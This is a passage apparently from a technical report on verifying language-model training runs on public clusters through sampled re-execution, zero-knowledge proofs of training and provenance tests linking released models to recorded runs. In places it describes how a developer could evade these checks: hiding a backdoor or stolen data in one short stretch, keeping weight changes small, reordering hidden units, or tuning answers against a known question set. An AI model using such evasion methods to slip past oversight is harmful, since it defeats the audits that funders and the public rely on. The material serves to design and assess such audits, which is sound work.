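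None of these systems has been through a test resembling the example run, with billions of trained parameters spread over hundreds of GPUs.

### How many stretches to re-run

Re-running all 250 stretches would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier has to pick a sample. OVIG's approach is known as *optimistic verification*. The verifier accepts the record by default, checks random parts of it, and relies on penalties to make cheating a bad bet. If a share $f$ of the stretches is false, and the verifier re-runs $k$ random ones and recognises every false one, the chance of finding at least one is

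$$1 - (1 - f)^k.$$

If 5% are false, 59 stretches give a 95% chance of detection:

$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$$

(The real chance is slightly higher, because the verifier wouldn't draw the same stretch twice.)

The number 59 doesn't depend on how many stretches there are, so it takes less work if they are shorter:

| | 250 stretches of 1,000 steps | 2,500 stretches of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training re-run | 24% | 2.4% |
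| Cost | about 8,000 GPU-hours | about 800 GPU-hours |
| Checkpoint storage | 28 TB | 280 TB |
| Chance of catching 5% false stretches | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of catching a single false stretch | 24% | 2.4% |

Using ten times the storage saves about 7,200 GPU-hours, which could be a good trade for a funder with plenty of disk space. Re-running shorter stretches of training also allows a tighter tolerance.

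### A small change in a long run

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of sampling. If only one stretch is false, the chance of finding it equals the share of stretches that the verifier re-runs. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the verifier would have to repeat 95% of the training.

One 100-step stretch contains 400 million tokens, enough for a developer to train on a stolen medical database or insert a backdoor. A backdoor might need far fewer, since the title of a 2025 study that Liu and Sharma cite says the number of poisoned samples required is nearly constant. If a few hundred short documents are enough, they would fit into a single step.

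Penalties don't fully solve this. With a detection rate of 2.4%, a penalty would have to be more than 42 times the developer's expected gain to deter them. Losing access to a public cluster is unlikely to be that large a loss for a company.

Sampling single steps works much better for changes of medium size. Suppose a developer falsifies 300 consecutive steps within one 1,000-step stretch. Re-running 59 of the 250 stretches finds this 24% of the time. Training Witnesses repeats only 1% of the steps, but each false step has its own chance of being checked:

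$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

It therefore finds the change 95% of the time with about a twenty-fourth of the recomputation. This assumes that the recorder is secure and that repeating a changed step always reveals the change. The chance of finding a single false step is only 1%.

A verifier can also choose some stretches deliberately. Proof-of-learning, as Arun and colleagues describe it, re-runs those in which the weights changed most. A developer who knows this can keep the changes small to avoid selection, so the rule is a poor one by itself. It would be better to draw most of the sample at random and choose the rest from stretches that look suspicious in the less compute-intensive memorisation tests. It would also be sensible to re-run the last stretch every time, because no later training can make the model forget what it learned there.

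### Where and when to re-run

The simplest place to re-run confidential work is the cluster where it first ran. The operator can give the verifier an account that can read the committed files but has no internet access and can export only a short report. But the verifier still sees the developer's data and weights, and Su and colleagues say that OVIG offers no data privacy during an audit. Avoiding disclosure altogether would require a zero-knowledge proof.

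If the operator is also under suspicion, another site has to do the re-run, because the operator could falsify a result produced on its own machines. Moving the files is easy, since two checkpoints and the data for one stretch of training come to about 240 gigabytes. Differences in hardware are the bigger obstacle. LUMI has AMD GPUs and JUPITER has Nvidia GPUs, so a check of one machine's work on the other would have to accept results that match within a tolerance. To set that tolerance, someone would first need to measure how much results differ between the two machines when nobody has tampered with them.

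The funder should reserve hours for the re-runs when it grants the allocation. The example run and 59 long re-runs take about 41,700 GPU-hours in total, which fits within EuroHPC's 50,000-hour Fast Lane if trial runs and crashes use no more than the remaining 8,300 or so.

Re-runs are best done within weeks, because the machine could be gone if a dispute arises years later. A saved container preserves the program and its libraries, but not the GPU's driver and firmware or the network layout. The developer should record the driver and firmware versions, but a verifier may not be able to install them on newer machines.

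One cheap precaution is to keep a stretch of training that the verifier has already re-run successfully. Years later, another verifier can re-run both this stretch and a disputed one on new hardware. If both results differ from the record by about the same amount, the new hardware is probably the cause. If only the disputed stretch differs greatly, the developer needs to explain the difference.

### When a stretch doesn't match

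A failed check is weak evidence by itself. Suppose that each honest stretch has a 0.5% chance of failing because of rounding, slightly above the highest rate that Su and colleagues measured for single steps before they widened the limits. If failures are independent, the chance that an honest developer fails at least one of 59 checks is

$$1 - 0.995^{59} \approx 26\%.$$

Requiring two failures before taking action would reduce this to under 4%. But it would also reduce the chance of catching a developer from 95% to 80% when 5% of the stretches are false. A better response to one failure is to investigate it.

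The verifier should first run the same stretch again on the same hardware. If the runs still disagree with the record, the verifier and the developer can use Verde's search to locate the problem. They save hashes every 100 steps, then every 10 steps within the first part that differs, and then at every step. This takes 30 hashes and 1,110 steps for each side, as long as their runs are repeatable to the last bit. Where the difference starts, and what it looks like, says a lot about the cause:

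| What the re-runs show | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| They differ from each other as much as from the record | Rounding | Fix the software settings or measure the tolerance again |
| Every step is slightly off | An unrecorded setting or a different library version | Try the likely alternatives |
| One step is wrong, and the later steps follow correctly from it | A hardware fault or an altered batch | Test the GPUs that ran the step, using the job record to find them |
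| Many steps match only with different data | Substituted data, or a mistake in the data order | Ask for the data that the run actually used, and re-run more stretches |

An honest developer can usually help explain a mismatch. If they say they lowered the learning rate halfway through and forgot to log it, the verifier can make that change and re-run that part of the training. A match supports the explanation, although it doesn't show that the omission was accidental. The operator's logs may help with that, for instance if they record an edit to the settings file during the run.

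Srivastava and colleagues treat a trainer who refuses to hand over requested evidence in time as having failed the audit. A funder needs a softer rule for lost files, because disks fail. It could accept one missing checkpoint if the developer reported the loss before the verifier drew the sample. The re-run would then cover the longer stretch between the checkpoints on either side. A developer who reports the loss only after the draw should get much less benefit of the doubt.

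## Checking the record with zero-knowledge proofs

To repeat part of a training run, a verifier needs the developer's data and weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer keeps both secret and gives the verifier a file showing that the training followed the declared procedure. The verifier can usually check this file in seconds, but producing it takes far more computation than the training did, and nobody has yet produced one for the full training of a large language model.

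### What the developer proves

Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, defined this kind of proof. The developer publishes commitments to a dataset $D$, the starting weights $\theta_0$ and the final weights $\theta_T$, then proves that the committed values satisfy

$$\theta_T = \mathrm{Train}(\theta_0, D)$$

where Train is the declared procedure, including its settings and random seed. A false claim has only a negligible chance of passing. The verifier learns that the equation holds and nothing else about the data or the weights.

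A zero-knowledge proof usually doesn't hide the training procedure, because the program that checks the proof has to encode it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the procedure is often a trade secret. A company that uses these proofs to keep its data private might therefore still have to reveal how it trains.

### One training step as equations

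Proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so the developer first has to turn the training step into equations between whole numbers. Take a model with a single weight of 3.0, which multiplies its input by that weight. The input is 2, the right answer is 10, and the learning rate is 0.1. The program stores the weight $W$, the answer $Y$ and everything it computes from them in tenths:

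| Operation | Equation | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | $P = W \times x$ | 60 = 30 × 2 |
| Error | $E = P - Y$ | −40 = 60 − 100 |
| Gradient | $G = E \times x$ | −80 = −40 × 2 |
| Update | $10W' = 10W - G$ | 380 = 300 + 80 |

The new weight is 38 tenths, or 3.8. These equations are called *constraints*, and the developer proves that the committed numbers satisfy all of them. A developer who claimed a new weight of 3.9 would fail, because 390 does not equal 380. Every rounding adds more constraints. If this update had left a remainder, for example, the developer would also have to supply it and prove that it was between 0 and 9.

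A real model multiplies large matrices, and checking a product can take much less work than computing it. Suppose the developer claims that $C = AB$. The verifier picks a random vector $r$ and checks whether $A(Br) = Cr$. A wrong product almost always fails this check. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, computing the product takes 69 billion multiplications and the check takes 50 million.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a protocol called *sumcheck* that does something similar with matrices the verifier never sees. It reduces a claim about a sum of $2^n$ terms to $n$ short rounds, and in each round the verifier sends a random number the developer couldn't have prepared for. For functions such as exponentials, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed beforehand.

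### Why proving costs so much more than training

Xia and colleagues give several reasons why the developer's side remains slow despite these shortcuts. GPUs are built for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The developer also has to commit to the intermediate values of the computation, which ordinary training throws away. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the proving program allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The program fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because it handles one layer at a time.

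Rounding causes a different problem, because the random check on matrix products needs exact arithmetic. In the 16-bit arithmetic of ordinary training, $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ round differently, so even a correct product can fail the check. Existing systems avoid this by proving a *fixed-point* version of the model, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit, as in the example above. If the developer trained in the usual way, the proof covers only a close approximation of the computation the GPUs ran.

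### What existing systems can prove

An early system, *zkDL* (2023), proves single training steps. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kaizen, which produces a new proof after each step that covers all the steps so far. The proof is 1.63 megabytes however many steps it covers. But Kaizen takes 15 minutes per step, so proving the example's 250,000 steps would take seven years, and its test network was 800 times smaller than the example model.

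Newer systems can handle models with billions of parameters because they prove less about how the model was trained. VeriLoRA covers only LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also proves LoRA steps and combines the proofs into one certificate for the run. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does not prove the training steps. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it.

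| System | Largest model | What it proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | 200 million parameters in its first version | One training step | Under a minute |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 10 million | All steps so far | 15 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | One LoRA step | 2–4 minutes |
| Verifiable fine-tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | Not reported | A LoRA run | 17–31 seconds per step |
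| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | The finished model's loss on chosen text | 131 seconds |

All five prove fixed-point arithmetic, not the floating-point arithmetic of ordinary GPU training.

VeriLoRA reports a slowdown of about 1,000 times compared with an ordinary training step. Xia and colleagues measured it on a 7-billion-parameter model and found a slowdown of 5,000 to 11,100 times, depending on input length. Wang helped write both papers, so this isn't an independent test, but he had no obvious reason to make VeriLoRA look slow. At the rates Xia and colleagues measured, proving the example run would take 170 to 370 million GPU-hours, or roughly three and a half to eight years on all of Isambard-AI. The actual time would probably be longer, because full training changes every weight at every step, whereas LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so the developer can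 commit to them once.

The time for zkLLMPoT is also less reliable than it looks, because Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on synthetic numbers and added up the results instead of timing a complete proof.

A method presented at the CCS security conference in 2025 also avoids proving each step. The developer shows only that the final weights are close to the best possible weights $\theta^*$ for the committed data. For simple models such as regularised logistic regression, the loss has a single lowest point and curves upwards everywhere at some minimum rate $\mu$, so

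$$\|\theta_T - \theta^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla L(\theta_T)\|}{\mu}.$$

A small gradient is therefore enough to show that the weights are close to the optimum, however many steps the training took, but this isn't guaranteed for a language model's loss.

The proving software can have flaws too. Xia and colleagues found that altered weights still passed in a modified version of zkLLM, a system for proving a language model's outputs, because the code didn't tie the weight values to the claim. A funder that relies on proofs should have someone audit the software that makes and checks them.

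### The June 2026 blueprint

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed proving only random samples of the training, but in the GPU's real arithmetic. Their design works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of every operation in a training step. The specification stays private.
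2. The auditor picks random items from the dataset. The developer runs one step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, such as the layer's input and output. Network taps or attested network cards separately hash the traffic between servers.
4. The auditor later picks a step, one of its intermediate results and some random entries in that result. The developer re-runs the step from stored weights, then proves that the entries match the earlier hashes and that the arithmetic behind them was correct, including the rounding.

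The re-run has to match the original to the last bit, so the whole design depends on deterministic training.

Sampling is what makes the proofs feasible. If 1% of the entries in a result are false and the auditor checks 4,605 at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is

$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}.$$

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one sampled step for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. Checking every entry would take about 170 years on the same machines, mostly because each multiplication and addition in 16-bit arithmetic needs around 90 constraints.

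A developer could also use the design to prove that a run stayed below a declared amount of compute, such as the EU AI Act's threshold. Each step's proof would include a running total of FLOP, and no valid proof would exist once the total passed the declared limit. This would be stronger evidence than the self-reported figures regulators now receive.

### Comparing 2–10% with 500,000-fold

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2–10% to the compute needed for training. They contrast this with an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues, who put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at about 500,000-fold. For the example run, the new estimate implies 700 to 3,400 extra GPU-hours, compared with 17 billion under the earlier one, which would take all of Isambard-AI about 350 years.

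The two figures measure different things. The 2–10% covers what the developer does during training, mainly making the run repeatable and hashing the intermediate results. The proofs require additional computation and cover only samples. Proving one sampled step of the 405-billion-parameter model takes an estimated 7,200 GPU-hours, assuming a batch of 2,048 tokens. Ordinary training on that batch would take about 13 seconds of H100 time at 40% efficiency, so the proof needs around two million times as much computation as the step. The total stays low only because the auditor asks for so few proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a mix of 10,610 challenges, only ten of them covering a full step, over a 100,000-step run, and put the cost at $326,000 for a $100 million run.

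Sampling also leaves gaps like those in re-execution. A developer who changes far fewer than 1% of a result's entries may escape detection, and most of the suggested challenges check only one operation in one step. A developer who trained on a forbidden batch for a few steps could probably hash false intermediate results computed from the declared batch. Catching this might require one of the compute-intensive proofs that covers the whole step and compares it with the network traffic.

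Most of the blueprint's performance figures are untested targets. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues did measure the largest part of the 2–10% overhead, the slowdown from making training repeatable, and found it to be 1.6–8.2%. But their test used a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s and excluded a common method of splitting each layer across several GPUs. For that method, the repeatable settings they tried cut communication speed by 64–89%.

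They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months (mid-2029) and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the gradient calculation in real GPU arithmetic, which nobody has done even for a model with a million parameters. They accept that failure would mean redesigning the protocol. Another problem is that chips sometimes miscalculate without reporting an error, which could make an honest developer fail a check. At the cited rates, this would happen between zero and about three times in the example run.

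The blueprint also omits reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Developers of the most capable models commonly use both, so a working proof of concept would still cover only part of current practice.

### When a public cluster would need a proof

For most projects on a public cluster, re-execution inside the operator's facility is a better check than a zero-knowledge proof. The files and the right GPUs are already there. Even if proving a step takes only 1,000 times as much computation as running it, proving one step takes as much as re-running 1,000. A proof may also add little secrecy, since the operator's administrators can normally read the developer's files.

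A proof is worth the extra computation when nobody the verifier trusts is allowed to see the files. The clearest case is a government that wants to check a state-backed company in another country. The company won't show its weights to foreign inspectors, and the inspectors won't trust a re-run on machines owned by the state they are checking. Hospitals may face a similar problem if the law stops them from showing patient records to an auditor. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) adapts proofs of training to *federated learning*, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data.

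For now, the verifier could check only a narrow claim. With zkLLMPoT, for instance, a newspaper could test whether a secret model predicts one of its articles suspiciously well. A suspiciously good prediction would suggest that the model had memorised the article, though it wouldn't show how the text got into the training data. At the rate Liang and colleagues report, committing to the 8-billion-parameter model's weights would take 17 to 19 minutes, and the proof perhaps another minute or two.

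A developer can keep the option of a fuller proof open by filing a Poseidon root of the dataset now, alongside the usual one. Poseidon is a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs, and proving a SHA-256 calculation takes about 100 times as many constraints as proving one with Poseidon. Filing the extra root would take little effort, and a root added later would be weaker evidence.

### What even a perfect proof leaves open

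Even a perfect proof, like a hash, can't show whether the committed data is what the developer says it is. Akgül and colleagues include licences and limits on each source in the developer's commitment. Their system proves that the training stayed within those limits, but it has to assume that the licence labels are correct.

Better cryptography won't remove this problem by itself. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies computations whose correctness depends on an outside source, such as a person's judgement. It shows, in a standard idealised model of hash functions, that no zero-knowledge proof method can work for all such computations. Such a method is possible if the source signs its answers. A publisher could therefore sign a licence for each document, and the developer could prove that every document in the dataset had a valid signature without revealing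 the documents. The verifier would still have to trust the publisher to sign licences only for documents it owns.

Proofs can't reveal runs that the developer never declared, either. The verifier still needs the operator's log to find unexplained GPU-hours, and neither the log nor the proof would contain any trace of a model trained on rented GPUs elsewhere.

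## Linking a released model to a recorded run

Re-execution and zero-knowledge proofs cover training only up to a checkpoint in the cluster's storage. The public downloads a model as a file or uses it through a chatbot on a company's servers, so a verifier still has to work out how that model relates to the checkpoint.

### When the file is the same

In the easiest case, the developer publishes the 16-gigabyte weights file whose hash it filed at the end of the run. Anyone can download the file, hash it in about 16 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second, and look for the hash in the log. A match shows that the published file is identical to the one the developer hashed at the end of the run.

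A mismatched file hash shows much less than a match, because developers often split the weights into several files, edit the descriptive header or convert everything to another file format, all of which change the hash without changing the model. The developer can therefore also file a hash for each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix), computed from its name, dimensions, number format and values. If somebody retrains only the last few layers, the hashes of the other layers still match and link the model to the recorded run, since two independent runs would not produce identical matrices by chance.

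A hash in a cluster's log is useful only to someone who knows which cluster to ask. *Model signing* attaches evidence to the release itself. With the model-signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, the publisher hashes every file in the model's folder and signs a list of the hashes. A valid signature shows who signed the files and that they haven't changed since, but not how the model was made.

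A signed build record can fill that gap. In-toto, an open format for such records, pairs file hashes with a signed statement about the files, such as which process produced them and from which inputs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses this format and grades how trustworthy the build process is. At its first build level, a record has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it, and at the third, the service also keeps the signing key away from the user's build steps. The last requirement matters most on a public cluster, because a record that only the developer signs is a self-report. The operator's launcher could instead sign an in-toto statement that lists the job numbers, the dataset's root and the hashes of the starting and final weights.

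Most published models come with much weaker evidence of their origins. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes parentage on Hugging Face, which hosts 2.9 million model repositories, as almost entirely an honour system. Publishers may name the model they started from, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. An earlier study it cites found that over 60% of the models documented no parent.

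### What breaks the match

People usually modify released models. They fine-tune a model, merge it with another by averaging the weights, *quantise* it (store the weights with fewer bits) or *prune* it (remove some of the weights). The result is a *derivative model*, and the hash of its weights won't match any hash in the original log.

If the person who made the derivative cooperates, the verifier can often restore the link. Merging and quantising take little computation, so the verifier can apply the same recipe to the recorded weights and compare hashes. A fine-tuning run needs its own training record, starting from the recorded model's hash. Without cooperation, the verifier has to rely on statistical evidence.

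### Comparing two sets of weights

Mu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Provenance via Model DNA* that the distance between two models' weights is an unreliable sign of descent. Distance alone therefore can't link a released model to a recorded run, because the verifier can't know how far further training would have moved the weights.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use a symmetry instead. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order. If someone reorders them and rearranges the connected weights to match, the model behaves exactly as before, and training was just as likely to produce the reordered version. The verifier makes $T$ randomly reordered copies of the recorded model and measures how similar each one is to the suspect. If the two models started from independent random weights (the null hypothesis), the original should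 be no closer to the suspect than the copies are. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme under the null hypothesis, is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies at least as similar as the original}}{T + 1}.$$

With 99 copies, $p$ can't go below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster version. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with its closest match in the other and checks whether the paired units occupy the same positions. Among 210 pairs of models with the Llama 2 architecture, they identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models was Llemma, a version of Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens.

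A thief can defeat these tests by reordering the hidden units of the stolen model. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another test that first lines up the units of the two models. It doesn't give exact p-values, but its output was close to zero for every related pair they tried, even after they retrained whole layers from scratch.

A low p-value doesn't show which model came first, or whether both came from a third. The training record can help determine this. If the recorded run did start from weights generated by the logged seed, it wasn't derived from another model, so a related suspect model must descend from that run. If the developer started from a downloaded model instead, the suspect may be another descendant of that download.

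Bin Adil and Aamir's tool needs to download only 100–300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. In their test, it identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. The test was small enough that a tool that falsely matches 2.8% of unrelated pairs would still have about a 5% chance of making no false matches in 107 tries.

The tool can also estimate what went into a merge. Most merging methods produce something close to a weighted average of the parents, so if $y$ is a sample of the merged model's weights and $x_i$ is the same sample from parent $i$, then

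$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

The tool finds the shares $\alpha_i$ that fit best. For one published merge, it came within 0.011 of the true shares. This works only if the verifier has samples from all the main parents.

Heavy pruning is harder to handle. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that removing whole structures from a model made weight-based fingerprints fail, although a fingerprint based on the model's attention patterns survived. However, pruning a model to hide its origin also makes the model worse. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026), removing around half of the weights substantially damaged the quality of language models.

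A planted mark is another option. Deng and colleagues detected the last of their chained marks with 99% accuracy, but only on small image and text classifiers.

A similarity score settles little by itself, as a July 2025 dispute recounted by Bin Adil and Aamir shows. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and no neutral party could re-run the analysis. A training record that began from a logged seed and that outsiders had checked would have been much better evidence for either side.

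### The data-order test

If the suspect model runs on a company's servers, the verifier can't inspect its weights. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, instead use the order in which the original model saw its training data. Their test relies on a finished model being slightly better at predicting text from late in its training run, the same memorisation effect that Choi and colleagues use to check transcripts. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, reports that better methods showed that order affects memorisation, after early experiments on the Pythia models had suggested it made no difference.

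The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the recorded training run, including the random shuffle of its data. The verifier samples $n$ training sequences $x_i$, which the developer used at positions $t_i$ in the run, and computes

$$\phi = \rho\left(\left\{\log \frac{\mu(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)}\right\},\ \{t_i\}\right).$$

Here $\mu(x_i)$ is the probability that the suspect model assigns to the sequence, and $\mu_0(x_i)$ is the probability from a reference model unrelated to the run. Dividing by $\mu_0(x_i)$ corrects for some text being easier to predict than other text. $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

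If the null hypothesis is true, every shuffle is equally likely given the suspect's probabilities. The distribution of $\rho$ is then known whatever the data contain, which gives a p-value without assumptions about the suspect model. For large samples, $\rho$ is about $\rho\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from zero.

The correlations are typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many sequences. A correlation of 0.01 gives $p \approx 0.0008$ with 100,000 sequences and $p \approx 10^{-23}$ with a million.

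Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They report p-values of at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases, although their detailed results show seven exceptions. Three of the exceptions gave no convincing signal, but those fine-tunes had also become much worse at predicting the original training text. For models unrelated to the recorded orders, every p-value was above 0.1.

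The signal was also still detectable in one OLMo model after it had trained on another 544 billion tokens. The p-value for the model's first pass through the data was still below $10^{-10}$.

The test also exposed an apparent labelling mistake. According to its documentation, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on a deduplicated version of the dataset. Its probabilities correlated with the order of the original dataset, with a p-value of about $10^{-60}$, but not with the order of the deduplicated version.

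The p-value depends heavily on the reference model. For one 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and 20 million tokens, it was $8 \times 10^{-20}$ with a reference of the same size trained on nearly the same data in a different order. It was 0.008 with Llama 3 as the reference and 0.21 with no reference. A Pythia reference with 410 million parameters still gave $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$. For the example model, training a reference smaller by the same factor would take roughly 2,000 GPU-hours.

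A public record of the data order makes the test much more convincing because the developer can't choose the order afterwards. Without one, a developer who wanted to falsely accuse a competitor could query the competitor's model, sort its own data by the resulting probabilities, and claim that this was the training order. The developer can disclose only part of the order, such as the positions of the Wikipedia articles, as Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest.

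### When only generated text is available

Sometimes the verifier can't query the suspect model and has only text the model may have generated, such as social media posts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods for this case.

One method looks for short runs of words that a model's output shares with the training data, and checks whether the matches come disproportionately from late in training. It requires no new training, but it needs a lot of text. The paper describing it puts the minimum at several hundred thousand tokens, but its results suggest the method needs more. With text from an unmodified 6.9-billion-parameter model, the median p-value was still 0.3 at 640,000 tokens. It fell to 0.025 at 1.28 million and to 0.002 at 6.4 million.

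The other method needs far less text but more computation. The developer goes back to a late checkpoint and repeats the end of the run several times, with the remaining data in a different order each time. If the text came from the original model, that model should give it a higher probability than the retrained copies do. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.001, but individual trials varied widely, partly because there were only two retrained copies for comparison. In tests on tiny models, the method lost its statistical power after fine-tuning on as little as 1% of the amount of data in the original run.

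In the example run, repeating the last 3,000 steps would take about 400 GPU-hours per copy, or 4,000 for ten. The developer would need the full checkpoint from step 247,000, so it shouldn't discard that checkpoint's optimizer state to save space.

### Stemma

A verifier who can ask a chatbot questions but can't see its probabilities has another option. In Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, the evidence consists of shared mistakes, much as historians of manuscripts trace copies through shared errors. It works as follows:

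1. The verifier gives the source model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the options in different orders.
2. It keeps questions to which the source consistently gives the same wrong answer, and prefers those where the source is confident and an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake.
3. It puts the best 40 questions to the suspect, each with the options in four different orders.
4. The score is the share of the 160 replies that repeat the source's wrong answer.

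Zhang and colleagues tested this on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, including fine-tunes, merges and quantised versions. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of unrelated pairs, the method detected 87.8% of related ones. In a separate test with different system prompts, sampling settings and added documents, it detected 93.5%.

These rates are good enough to justify an investigation but not to settle it. If a funder screened 1,000 chatbots, ten of which descended from the recorded model, it could expect about nine correct flags and ten false ones. Zhang and colleagues also say their scores shouldn't be the sole basis for an accusation.

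The method relies on the suspect model's owner not trying to evade the test. An owner who knew which public question set the verifier used could change the model's answers to those questions. The method also gives no exact p-value, so its error rate depends on how closely the models in the benchmark resemble the ones under investigation. Tests of this kind are particularly likely to mistake independent models for related ones when they learned from similar data. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that an older method based on similar outputs rated two independently trained Pythia models as more alike than one of them and its own fine-tune. Projects on public clusters often use the same public datasets, so a funder should include independent models trained on shared data when it sets the threshold.

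### Three cases

Suppose three models appear a year after the developer finishes the 8-billion-parameter model.

If somebody posts a 16-gigabyte file under a new name and its hash matches the one in the log, the file is an exact copy of the recorded weights, with no realistic chance of a coincidence. If somebody has repackaged the file, the tensor hashes will still match. A match doesn't prove that the recorded training produced those weights, so the verifier also needs the launcher's signed statement and successful re-runs. Nor does it show who posted the file or whether they had permission.

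A company may sell access, through an interface, to a chatbot that seems to be a fine-tune of the model. If the interface returns the probabilities of text that the verifier submits, the data-order test is the best choice. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that querying 64 million tokens would cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of a small OpenAI model. If the interface returns only generated text, the verifier can estimate the probabilities by prompting the model to continue each passage. In an experiment with 3 million passages from the training data of an OLMo model, one continuation per passage gave a p-value of $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$.

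A result such as $p = 10^{-12}$ would be very strong evidence that the chatbot depends on the recorded run. An error would more likely come from a mistaken assumption than from chance. For instance, the reference model may not have been independent, or the data may not have been properly shuffled. If the company's query limits make the test impossible, Stemma is an alternative that needs only 160 answers plus some for calibration, but its result would be much weaker.

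**A new model trained on the outputs.** Another company trains a model from random weights on a billion tokens generated by the example model, which is a form of *distillation*. The weight tests don't help here, because Zhu and colleagues count distilled models as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation invisible to weight analysis. Stemma's benchmark includes models labelled as distilled, but those models started from the same base weights, so its results don't show whether the method would work on this model.

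The data-order test could work in principle, because the new model depends on the recorded run through the text. But Kuditipudi and colleagues didn't test it on models of this kind, and the signal could be too faint to find, so a negative result would be very weak evidence against a link.

The verifier's chances are much better if the new model has its own training record. In the experiments, the word-matching method needed far less than a billion tokens of text, so the verifier could apply it directly to the new model's training data. A positive result would show that some of this text came from the example model or one of its descendants, but not that the company had broken any rule by using it.

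### Four different conclusions

A press release could describe any of these results as proof of "where the model was trained", but that phrase can refer to any of four separate claims.

| Claim | Exact copy | Fine-tune behind an interface | New model trained on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It descends from that run | Yes, if the record of the run is sound | Very strong evidence if the data-order test succeeds | Not through its weights, though its training text may show a link |
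| It was wholly trained there | Yes, if the run started from random weights | No, unless the fine-tuning also took place there | No, unless it has its own record there |
| The declared data were used | As far as the re-runs show | Supported for the original run, unknown for the fine-tuning | Unknown without its own record |
| No other data were used | Only if every step has been checked | Unknown | Unknown |

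Descent is the easiest of these to establish, and the tests are useful because later training doesn't erase the evidence. For the same reason, they can't show that a model was trained entirely in the recorded run. The OLMo model still passed after training on another 544 billion tokens, so a verifier can't infer from a tiny p-value that a model has had little further training since it left the cluster.

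The data-order test also gives some evidence that the developer used the declared data, since the correlation would not appear if the declared order had nothing to do with the run. But the correlation is an average over a sample, so omitting a tenth of the dataset would weaken it only slightly, and the verifier would have no baseline precise enough to detect the change. Re-running parts of the training gives better evidence of which data the developer used.

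None of the descent tests shows whether the model was also trained on other data. The p-value of the data-order test is valid whatever else the model learned from, which makes the test robust but also means that a secret dataset could leave the result almost unchanged. To rule out such a dataset, the verifier would have to re-run the whole training. If someone later fine-tuned the model elsewhere, the re-run would cover only the original training, and whoever did the fine-tuning would have to account for it.

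## What the records cannot show about deployment and use

The training record ends when the developer copies the 16-gigabyte weights file off the cluster. The operator may log that a file of that size left, but cannot follow it. A funder may care far more about what happens next. For example, a company could win free compute by promising a medical assistant, train exactly the model it described, pass every check on the training record, and then sell the model to people who write fraudulent emails.

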